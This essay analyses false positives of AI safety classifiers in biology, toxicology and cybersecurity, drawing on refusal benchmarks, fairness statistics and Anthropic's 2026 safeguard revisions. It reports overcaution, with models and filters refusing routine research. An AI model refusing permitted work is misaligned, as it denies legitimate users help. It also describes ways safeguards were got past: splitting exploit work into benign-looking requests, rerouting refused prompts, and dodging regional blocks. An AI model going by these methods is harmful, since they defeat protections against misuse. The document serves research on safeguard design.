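Developers defend a low threshold by citing how much harm misuse could do. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, that skilled attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. It knew the broad block would frustrate legitimate users but judged it worthwhile.

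A small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe can justify many wrong blocks. Suppose an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion and each wrong block costs $10. If blocking a class of requests lowers the probability of the pandemic by one in a million, the expected benefit is $10 million, enough to justify a million wrong blocks. If it lowers the probability by only one in a billion, the expected benefit is $10,000, enough to justify 1,000. Nobody has measured that reduction to within a factor of a thousand, so people who agree on everything else can reach opposite conclusions about whether the blocks are justified.

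One could also argue that the block left biologists no worse off than if the model had never been released. A biologist whose questions fell back to Opus 4.8 in June 2026 had roughly the same help as before the launch, while people in other fields gained a better model. This argument is weaker when a company tightens safeguards on a model that people already use, as Anthropic did when it restored Fable 5 in July with a classifier that flagged more ordinary programming.

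Critics reply that the burden falls on the people who build defences. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it was tangentially related to cybersecurity. Complaints from launch week don't show how common the problem was. But if blocked people would have developed vaccines or repaired software, *B* must include the attacks and outbreaks that their work would have prevented. A developer that counts only lost time will set the threshold too low, and may increase the risk it is trying to reduce.

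Critics can also ask what the block prevents. Anthropic's evidence is partial. In one trial for the Fable 5 system card, seven chemists with doctorates worked on a novel chemical weapons scenario with the underlying model, while three others had only the internet. The company reports that the model gave significant help beyond what the internet provided. But the trial was small, and it compared the model only with the internet. Users whom the safeguards stop can still ask Opus 4.8, so the block's value depends on how much more an attacker could do with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8.

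In one cybersecurity case, blocking seems to have prevented very little. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained the new classifier to block the technique, and the classifier now does so in over 99% of cases. The US government had imposed export controls on the model after learning of Amazon's report, and Anthropic had suspended access for all users, so blocking the technique may still have been worthwhile as a way to restore confidence.

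Anthropic accepts the general principle in a later post on the same safeguards. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and thinks it is beneficial to let the model find and fix the rest. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the lowest rating to one that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools. However, Anthropic says in the post that the safety margin still blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, a category that includes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Blocking those requests directly prevents little harm, so the justification has to be that it helps to catch similar-looking requests that are more dangerous. Anthropic hasn't published how many extra harmful requests the wider margin stops for each harmless one it blocks.

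### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Even if a threshold minimises total harm, adjacent users may object that they bear too much of it. One possible standard of fairness is that innocent people in every group should face the same false-positive rate. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) calls this predictive equality and connects it with John Rawls's account of equal opportunity, which holds that people with the same talents and willingness to use them should have the same prospects. Applied here, the idea is that equally innocent people should have the same chance of avoiding a flag.

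The best-known dispute over this standard concerns COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate a defendant's chance of being arrested again. *Fairness in machine learning* (Robert Long, 2020) gives figures for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who were not rearrested, the news organisation ProPublica counted 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as wrongly labelled higher risk. The makers of COMPAS replied that their scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest for black and white defendants.

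Both sides had their facts right. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that a score can't generally satisfy both standards. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Innocent people have the same average score in each group.
- Guilty people have the same average score in each group.

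The proof is short. Let *p* be the share of guilty people in a group, known as its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of the innocent members and *y* the average score of the guilty ones. With calibrated scores, the average over the whole group has to equal *p*:

$$(1-p)x + py = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad (1-p)x = p(1-y)$$

The equation can hold for two groups with the same *x* and *y* only if their base rates are equal or if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. In the second case, every innocent person has a score of 0 and every guilty person a score of 1, so the prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. They don't recommend which condition to give up.

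Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives a related result for yes-or-no flags:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{share of guilty people caught}$$

Suppose 1% of people who ask about toxins are attackers, compared with 0.01% of people who ask about other topics. A monitor catches 90% of attackers in both groups, and 20% of the people it flags in each group are attackers. It therefore wrongly flags 3.6% of the innocent people who ask about toxins and 0.036% of the innocent people who ask about other topics. The first rate is about a hundred times higher, even though a flagged person is equally likely to be an attacker in both groups. A large gap in false-positive rates therefore doesn't by itself show that a monitor is biased against toxicologists.

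Long goes further and argues that equal false-positive rates have nothing to do with fairness as such. Any way of deciding under uncertainty exposes people to the risk of a mistake. In Long's view, a procedure is fair if its threshold gives proper weight to the interests of everyone exposed to that risk.

Long's example is a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers don't know people's heights, so they exclude everyone whose stride exceeds a certain length. A man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. In one set of numbers, among people short enough to go, the rule wrongly excludes 20 of 100 women and 40 of 80 men. To make those error rates equal, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

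A service can also easily equalize the rates without helping anyone. The invented service could meet the standard by flagging 30% of everyone, but it would then wrongly flag about 300,000 more people and leave the adjacent users no better off.

Brian Hedden reaches a similar conclusion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) by imagining people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the mark and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. Suppose one room has ten coins marked 90% and ten marked 10%, while the other has ten marked 60% and ten marked 40%. On average, half the coins in each room land heads. Of the coins that land tails, the predictor wrongly predicts heads for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. Hedden sees no unfairness in this difference because the predictor ignores which room people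 are in and uses the best possible evidence about each coin. Of the statistical criteria he examines, he concludes that only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

Toxicologists resemble the people with the 60% and 40% coins because their requests are ambiguous. But a developer can find out whether a user works in a hospital laboratory, while nobody can know more about a coin toss than the coin's bias. Kleinberg and colleagues' model takes the available information as given and treats everyone with the same recorded features as indistinguishable, whereas a developer decides what information to collect. If it could easily learn who the toxicologists are and chooses not to, the toxicologists have a complaint that doesn't depend on equal false-positive rates.

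Long's own standard allows two further complaints. The threshold may give adjacent users' interests too little weight, for example if the developer ignores how much a wrong block hinders a vaccine researcher. The scores may also be miscalibrated. If one in 50 requests scored 0.8 is harmful when they come from the general public, but only one in 100,000 when they come from hospital toxicologists, the score greatly overstates the toxicologists' risk. A classifier that misread harmless requests in a particular dialect would likewise overstate the risk from people who use it. To check for miscalibration, outsiders would need the precision of flags for each group, which they can't work out from the share of sessions with a fallback.

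This kind of fairness is also separate from the legal question of disparate impact, which depends on which groups the law protects. Toxicologists as such are unlikely to be a protected group.

### Judging a person by statistics

Acting against an individual because of a score can seem unjust even if the score is calibrated. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. If the organisers sue a randomly chosen spectator, the probability that this person didn't pay is 50.1%. That seems to meet the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", yet few people think the spectator should lose.

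The reporters in the anthrax example are in a similar position. A conversation picked at random from their cluster of nine has a 56% chance of being criminal, regardless of what the reporters did.

Philosophers disagree about what is missing from this kind of evidence. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that evidence against someone should have a suitable causal connection to what that person did. The number of people who climbed the rodeo fence has no such connection to any particular spectator. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) emphasise sensitivity, meaning whether the evidence would have been different if the person had been innocent.

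A user's own request does better on Thomson's test than membership of a cluster does, because the user wrote it for a reason. It still fails the sensitivity test when a toxicologist and a poisoner send the same question. A contract, an employer's confirmation or a record of what the user did with the answer would be better evidence, because each is more likely to differ between the toxicologist and the poisoner.

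Requiring individual evidence before every safeguard would be too strict. Airports search passengers without suspecting any of them, and a company that sends a question to a weaker model hasn't accused anyone of a crime. The objection matters more as the consequences get more severe. If the invented service banned everyone it flagged, it would remove 1,598 innocent people to stop 18 attackers. If a reviewer instead spent ten minutes on each flagged account, the reviews would take about 270 hours, or roughly seven weeks of one person's work.

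## Biologists, toxicologists and clinicians

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a flagged biologist's account may still not know whether the flag was right, because research on treatments and research on weapons often involve the same organisms, molecules and methods. Examples include live vaccines and captopril, and Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse gives others. Several countries tried to turn botulinum toxin into a weapon, and doctors now inject tiny doses of it to treat migraines. In the 1950s and 1960s the CIA stockpiled saxitoxin, a poison from shellfish algae, for suicides and assassinations, and scientists rely on it to study how nerves signal.

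The same experiment can sometimes serve both protective and harmful purposes. Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, carry many genes that disable their hosts' immune defences. A researcher who learns which gene disables a particular defence can delete that gene to weaken the virus, but someone who wants a more dangerous virus can use the same finding to preserve the gene or strengthen its effect.

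Even a researcher's honest account of their work might not show whether it contributes to a weapons programme. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers in an effort to produce biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A monitor that flagged one of them for intending to build weapons would have been wrong about that person, even though the programme was making them.

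### How a developer builds and revises a biology classifier

Fable 5's biology safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI model that checks both requests and answers. Anthropic revised it in the summer of 2026 in four steps:

1. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate content to block from content to allow. They described benign uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments.
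2. They produced new training data based on the rules.
3. They retrained the classifier on that data.
4. They checked that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research while letting through more harmless requests.

A wrong flag can come from the rules, the training data or where the boundary between allowed and blocked requests lies, and the source affects who benefits from a revision. Suppose the rules allow questions about how vaccines work, but the training data includes few questions phrased the way nurses phrase them. The classifier may misread a nurse's question, and more varied data would help. But if the rules class a virologist's question about how to grow a virus as dual use, better data would only make the classifier block it more reliably. She needs a different rule or a way to show who she is.

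### What changed between June and November 2026

Anthropic's models from 2025 were too weak at biology to help a skilled user do dangerous research, so the company aimed their safeguards mainly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. By the time it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it no longer thought a narrow block was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the model underlying Fable 5 had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type of virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

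Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that it would divert some legitimate scientific work.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the small exam-question test from launch week, gives an idea of how broad the block was. The test, by an unnamed author, used 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long the body takes to rebuild phosphocreatine, an energy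 store in muscle, after hard exercise. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so a student whose question fell back to it would probably still have got an answer.

The author concludes that the classifier fired more often on school biology than on virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, a gap of four questions could be due to chance. The true rate for college medicine could plausibly have been from about 27% to 79%. The test predates Anthropic's August update, so its rates don't apply to the current classifier.

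That update, on 7 August, introduced the rewritten rules. Anthropic first said it had cut biology-related fallbacks across its products by 85%. In September, it said its safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first figure covers everyone who asks about biology, while the second excludes professional research. Even total biology-related fallbacks could fall by 85% without any change for researchers, if nearly all the fallbacks had come from patients and students.

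Anthropic expected healthcare professionals to benefit, as well as patients and students. It expected the professionals to get more help with clinical tasks, but its announcement included no separate figure for them.

Professional researchers gained much less, because their dual-use questions still went to a fallback model, now the newer Opus 5. When Anthropic offered discounted plans to academic laboratories in August, biologists and chemists could still use only its Opus-class models for their research. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, Fable keeps strong biology safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply through a verification programme to use Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards.

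Unverified researchers lose more when the fallback model is weaker. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with the unrestricted model. By November the gap between model families looked small on some tests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on designing new proteins that bind to a target. But Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the safeguards that apply to ordinary researchers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* warns that Opus may also block the diverted request.

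### How often safeguards block legitimate research

Independent tests suggest that this second block could be common in research. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) measured how AI systems respond to realistic laboratory work. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 red-team tasks, which are invented requests with a concealed danger. In one routine task, the user supplies the structure of alpha-cobratoxin and asks for small proteins that would bind to it, as an antivenom developer might. In one red-team task, the user asks how to produce a protein described in an attached file, and only analyzing the file reveals that the protein is toxic.

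The team ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each combining a model with software that lets it use tools. The models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, included Opus 4.8, the fallback model at Fable 5's launch, but not Fable 5. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, and nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both kinds of task. A biologist whose request fell back from Fable 5 to Opus could therefore get a good answer to an exam question but a refusal on a laboratory analysis.

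Most refusals came from filters that the provider runs separately from the model. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. The model can weigh the scientific details only if a request gets past the filter.

Letting the model judge might not help researchers much, though. In another version of the test, Wintermute and colleagues told the models that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked whether to accept it. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of red-team tasks in this version, compared with 13% when users just made the request. Few requests got past the filters, so these figures are preliminary, but they suggest that warning a model about possible danger also makes it more likely to reject ordinary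 work.

Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react mainly to wording, such as "pathogen" or "immune evasion". They point out that configurations which refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks (a correlation of 0.91). That fits their explanation, but a provider cautious about all biology would produce the same pattern. The gap between routine and red-team refusals widened as the biosafety level, a measure of the precautions a laboratory needs, rose from 1 to 3. This suggests that researchers who handle more dangerous organisms may receive more of the wrong flags.

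The design of the benchmark explains part of the gap. Many routine tasks contain alarming words, whereas the specialists wrote the red-team tasks to avoid such words and hid the danger in the data. A filter that relies on wording was bound to do badly on these tasks, and real attackers may be less careful about their wording. Wintermute and colleagues say only that refusing a routine task is stricter than the standard of the journals that published the original research, not that a perfect system would accept every such task.

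Many of the team work at LatchBio and American Wetware, two biotechnology companies with an interest in fewer refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, describing his daily experience with AI in May 2026 as "one of frustration". But their scoring may understate refusals, because about a tenth of the 5,136 runs produced no usable result and the team counted these as not blocked.

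The large providers don't publish their filters, so outsiders can't check what triggers them. As a partial substitute, LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tests six freely available classifiers on 40 of the routine tasks and 33 of the red-team tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most red-team tasks, 76%, but also blocked 22 of the 40 routine ones. Five of the six classifiers blocked a genetic toolkit for *Salmonella* and a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes, and four blocked a diagnostic test for Ebola.

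The classifiers' stated reasons were often irrelevant. Llama Guard 4 labelled the Ebola test "Code Interpreter Abuse". In its written reasoning, gpt-oss-safeguard classed the malaria project as defensive, but it blocked the request for containing a specific engineering design, which is normal in professional work. Some of these classifiers target harmful content in general rather than biological weapons, and the large providers' filters may make different mistakes.

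SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* is much more reassuring, concluding that most general models rarely refuse legitimate science. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, and SecureBio tested 52 models on them. The 144 prompts that every model should answer cover harmless biology, including questions close to dangerous subjects. Many models answered all of them, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75%.

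That conclusion depends on what counts as a wrong refusal. BioTIER includes another 149 prompts about dual-use research, which SecureBio thinks models should answer for verified researchers and refuse for the general public. A model for the general public therefore earns a point for refusing one of them, even if the user is an unverified virologist working on a vaccine. Wintermute and colleagues, by contrast, count published dual-use research as legitimate. Their tasks also involve several steps of work with data files, so a filter has more chances to trigger than it would with a single question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses BioTIER to evaluate a newer model, notes that a high refusal rate doesn't measure the harm of refusing legitimate requests.

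Most of the wrong refusals in BioTIER's harmless set were of questions closely related to dangerous subjects. So even under SecureBio's stricter definition of a wrong refusal, wrong refusals mostly affect people whose work is close to those subjects.

Some of that burden may be avoidable. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous and dual-use prompts rose by almost 30% over about three months, after Google added a filter, while refusals of harmless prompts did not increase. But such changes can happen without notice, so a model might refuse a virologist's question that it answered a few months earlier.

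A refusal is especially disruptive in automated research. A typical protein-design workflow predicts a structure, designs a molecule and simulates the result, and a refusal at any step can stop all the later ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) cites an earlier test of such workflows in which three of six leading models refused every task.

### Toxicologists, chemists and poison centres

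There is little direct evidence about toxicologists and chemists, and even less about poison centres. Anthropic gives no separate fallback rate for toxicology. SecureBio plans to extend BioTIER to chemistry but hadn't done so when it published its results, and the exam test included only 15 chemistry questions. None of these tests was designed around the questions poison centres get, such as how much dishwasher detergent is dangerous for a two-year-old.

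It is also unclear whether Fable 5 would answer such a question or fall back to Opus. The August update was meant to help with symptoms and clinical tasks, but toxicology questions still fall back, and treating an overdose involves both clinical work and toxicology. A fallback may be tolerable in an emergency if Opus answers well, but an outright refusal would waste time that the patient may not have.

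The closest evidence comes from RefusalBench, for which Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Within each set, the user requests the same kind of protein-design work on three targets. In one set, the first prompt is for a molecule that binds to a human protein, the second for one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third for one that binds to a toxin from *Staphylococcus* bacteria. The team classed each prompt as benign, borderline or dual-use, and put every protein that a standard database labels a toxin in the dual-use group.

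Each of 19 models received each of the 141 prompts five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high with Anthropic's models, but with so few models tested, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 78. A toxicologist's choice of provider could therefore greatly affect how often their prompts are refused.

Weidener and colleagues argue that a model's overall refusal rate is a poor measure of its safety, so they also score how well it separates the dual-use prompts from the benign ones. Grok 4.20 did best, with 0.787 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. The score is useful to a company serving the general public, but less so to a toxicologist. A model would score 1 if it helped with every human protein and refused all work on molecules that bind to toxins, even though such a molecule could be the start of an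 antidote.

The team also tested five models on 36 of the prompts, using four other wordings of the standing instruction that tells a model what role to play. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Explaining the context may therefore help a toxicologist with some providers and do almost nothing with others. Stable refusal rates also make it harder for a poisoner to get an answer by pretending to be a toxicologist.

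Weidener and colleagues cite an older test relevant to chemists, in which Noever and McKee asked four models about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while Mistral's model tried to answer all of them. Those models are long out of date, but the test shows that large differences between providers aren't new.

### The scientists Anthropic banned

Most people in the situations these tests cover would get a refusal or a weaker answer. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of research that the company thought could support the development of biological weapons, and the scientists in those cases lost their accounts.

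The most detailed case began in May 2026, when the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The researchers proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain and has no licensed treatment, to make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Such gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, and this combination led Anthropic to investigate.

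Investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It routed traffic through the United States to get around the regional block and used a service that kept no record of the content. Its developer also built a way to redirect prompts to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

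The platform's users later asked Claude to edit research documents that described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. That description could have been accurate or an attempt to disguise the work.

The other four cases differ in how much the safeguards blocked and how the researchers concealed their activity.

| Research | Signs of evasion | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
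| Adapting bird flu to mammals | US server and an anonymous email address | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses evade immunity | Anonymous reseller account with more than a dozen customers | Let Opus 5 draft a whole grant application |
| Venom molecules for painkillers and other drugs | Evasion of the regional block | Let most of the work proceed |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Evasion of the regional block and deliberately vague progress reports | Let most of the work proceed |

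The evidence of evasion is strong, but it doesn't show what the scientists intended. Anyone in an unsupported country has to get around the regional block to use Claude, whether they are working on a weapon or a painkiller. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Deliberate vagueness and the rerouting of prompts are more suspicious, because a scientist doesn't need them just to get access. But scientists may be vague to protect unpublished results, and those with harmless projects would also like a tool that avoids refusals. The platform's developer described the rerouting to Claude as a way to reduce excessive refusals. That could have been a cover story, but Wintermute and colleagues' results support the complaint that refusals are excessive.

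Anthropic says it banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, so those bans could be correct even if any suspicion about weapons was mistaken. Some people may also have lost access because of what a stranger did. The reseller account in the orthopoxvirus case had more than a dozen unrelated customers, only one of whom wrote the grant application. The others had presumably used an unauthorised service too, but the ban would have cut them off whatever they were researching.

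Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries. The New York Times reports that it did so partly because it was unsure of their aims. Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm," and Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the matter "an incredibly nuanced situation". Engadget quoted Klein under the headline *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, which goes well beyond what Anthropic claimed. If Anthropic had named the scientists, such headlines would have accused identifiable people of something nobody had established. But withholding the names also keeps outsiders from checking the flags.

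Whether the flags were right also depends on what the monitor is for. If its purpose is to stop research that could make a virus more dangerous, whoever does it, the chikungunya flag was correct on Anthropic's account of the facts. One argument for that standard is that a laboratory accident can release an altered virus even if everyone involved means well. If the purpose is to stop people who intend harm, Anthropic doesn't claim to know whether the flag was correct.

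Bans may also do the most harm to people who follow the rules. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within weeks with new subscriptions under new identities. A toxicologist who has one account in her own name and doesn't want to deceive anyone would have to persuade the company that it had banned her by mistake.

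## Security researchers and programmers

A reviewer may not be able to tell what a biologist's work is for, even after reading all of it. In security work, the reviewer can often tell by finding out whether the computer system's owner agreed to the break-in. Without that agreement, a penetration tester's ordinary steps, such as guessing a password, stealing an administrator's credentials and opening the payroll database, would be crimes.

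Testers usually prove they have permission with a contract that lists the systems they may attack and the dates of the test. Few people paste it into a prompt, and what they do paste may reveal little. Many homes and offices use the same private network addresses, such as 192.168.1.10, so a monitor can't use the address to distinguish a student's practice machine from a hospital's server. A tester can also exceed their authorisation partway through a job, for example by moving on to a company's payroll system when the contract covers only its website. A colleague with a broader contract might type the same commands.

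OpenAI tells developers that its approval to use a more permissive model doesn't define the scope of any particular job. It says developers, who have the contract, should check each sensitive security action their software proposes against the approved scope, refuse unauthorised actions and hold ambiguous ones for a person to decide.

Users can also tell the model that they have permission, but developers don't want models to accept such claims too easily, so an honest tester's explanation carries little weight. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, lists as one of the model's faults that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

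### Anthropic's four categories

After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list is organized by activity rather than by person, so the jobs in this table are illustrations.

| Category | What Anthropic intends | Example of a job | What this person might ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block all of it | Red-team tool developer | Code that gets past antivirus software, to see whether the client's staff notice |
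| High-risk dual use | Block it for now | Penetration tester | Help in moving from one compromised machine to the next |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Threat intelligence analyst | A list of an organisation's servers that are visible from the internet |
| Benign use | Allow it | Incident responder | An explanation of strange entries in a server's log |

The prohibited category includes ransomware, spyware and attacks on power or water systems. Anthropic put activities in this category because they help attackers far more than defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, including techniques for evading detection and for copying data out of a network. Red teams, which imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences, need both of these techniques.

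High-risk dual use covers much of offensive security work, including penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), bug bounty hunting (reporting flaws to companies for payment), and testing the security of industrial controls, telephone networks or payment systems. Anthropic acknowledges that this work is routine for security professionals, but expects to block it until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

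The low-risk category includes investigators who work from public sources, researchers who study the dark web, and cryptographers who test the protocols that protect web traffic. The benign category, which has the most people, includes programmers who debug or write secure code, network administrators, staff who install patches, malware analysts, students studying for security certificates, and anyone reading news about hacking.

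Some jobs cross these boundaries within a day. Taking malware apart to see how it works is classed as benign, but modifying or debugging it is prohibited. Some malware shuts down when it detects that it is running in a laboratory, so an analyst may have to modify a sample before it will run. Her questions would then move from the benign category to the prohibited one, though she is studying the same file for the same client.

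Anthropic's original rule on finding vulnerabilities, which excluded those that only Fable 5 could find, was even harder to apply. Neither a researcher nor a classifier can reliably predict whether a search will find such a vulnerability. What the rule excludes also changes as other tools improve. In December 2021, a model that could find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used software, would have given attackers a new ability. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so Anthropic would judge that the same model adds nothing by finding it.

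Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 sets a simpler rule. The model may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in binaries, the compiled files that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the binary. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for searching binaries. Some are researchers who examine routers or other devices whose manufacturers don't release the source code. Malware analysts also work with binaries, and the classifier is supposed to allow their work, so it has to judge what someone is looking for in the file.

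### Blocked by policy and blocked by mistake

When Fable 5.1 refuses a penetration tester, the classifier is working as Anthropic designed it, so better training data wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't with the virologist's questions about growing viruses. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the older model that answers in its place. A tester who pays for Fable therefore gets Opus 4.8 for much of the job. Anthropic directs these testers to its verification programme for security work.

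A programmer who gets a fallback while debugging has a different complaint, because the rules allow the request. Anthropic describes blocks on benign work both as likely false positives and as part of the safety margin. Staff did not decide that debugging was dangerous, but they chose a threshold knowing that it would catch some debugging. A better classifier or a narrower margin could therefore help the programmer.

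One reason for having a margin is that an attacker can assemble something harmful from harmless parts. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. It reported 11 possible breaks. One was the permitted task of finding and patching a flaw. In the other ten, the testers divided the job into requests that looked defensive or educational, such as fixes, tests for those fixes and small utilities, without revealing the target or the overall aim.

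Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four produced one, but only after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could get comparable results on their own. If so, a wider block on ordinary programming would have prevented little in these cases and affected many programmers.

The experiment also shows a disadvantage of relying on what users disclose. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective and let through those that concealed it. Penetration testers who explain their assignment in full may therefore get less help than intruders who split their task into separate requests.

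### Complaints and revisions in 2026

The first complaints came within days of Fable 5's launch in June. SC Media cites Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who couldn't get the model to read a blog post, and Matt Suiche, a security industry veteran. Suiche told TechCrunch that even asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work detecting attacks, responding to them and doing basic forensics.

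As an offensive researcher, Palmiotti would make many requests that count as high-risk dual use. But the requests in these three complaints mostly match activities that Anthropic later listed as benign, including secure coding, incident response and reading security news. The complaints are evidence of misread requests and a wide safety margin, as well as of professionals objecting to a rule.

The safeguards made attacks harder. According to SC Media, an automated attacker in Anthropic's tests succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The UK's AI Security Institute still needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it could get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, though it didn't complete a long attack. The institute called these results interim and warned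 against using the time taken to measure the safeguards' strength. An incident responder dealing with a live intrusion would probably switch to another tool rather than spend two days getting around a block, as a determined attacker might.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a classifier that flagged more routine coding, so people who had never thought of their work as security-related could also get a fallback.

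In September, Anthropic announced a 60% cut in wrong cybersecurity flags along with Fable 5.1, which reversed some of this. The company says its classifier now flags secure coding, patching known flaws, incident response and defensive configuration less often. These include the kinds of work that Suiche and Lee had complained were being flagged.

Joseph Perla, who founded a business that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Programmers are numerous and can change supplier, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to fix their wrong flags before those of penetration testers, a much smaller market.

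The trend continued in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. The 55% covers both harmful and harmless requests. If the safeguards are as strong, most of the extra requests that got through must have been harmless, but the figure doesn't show which professions sent them.

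### Codex users sent to an older model

Users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, have made similar complaints. When OpenAI introduced a verification programme for security work, it warned that its automated monitors might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted its policies and classifiers. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many Codex users it has wrongly flagged, so the evidence comes mainly from users.

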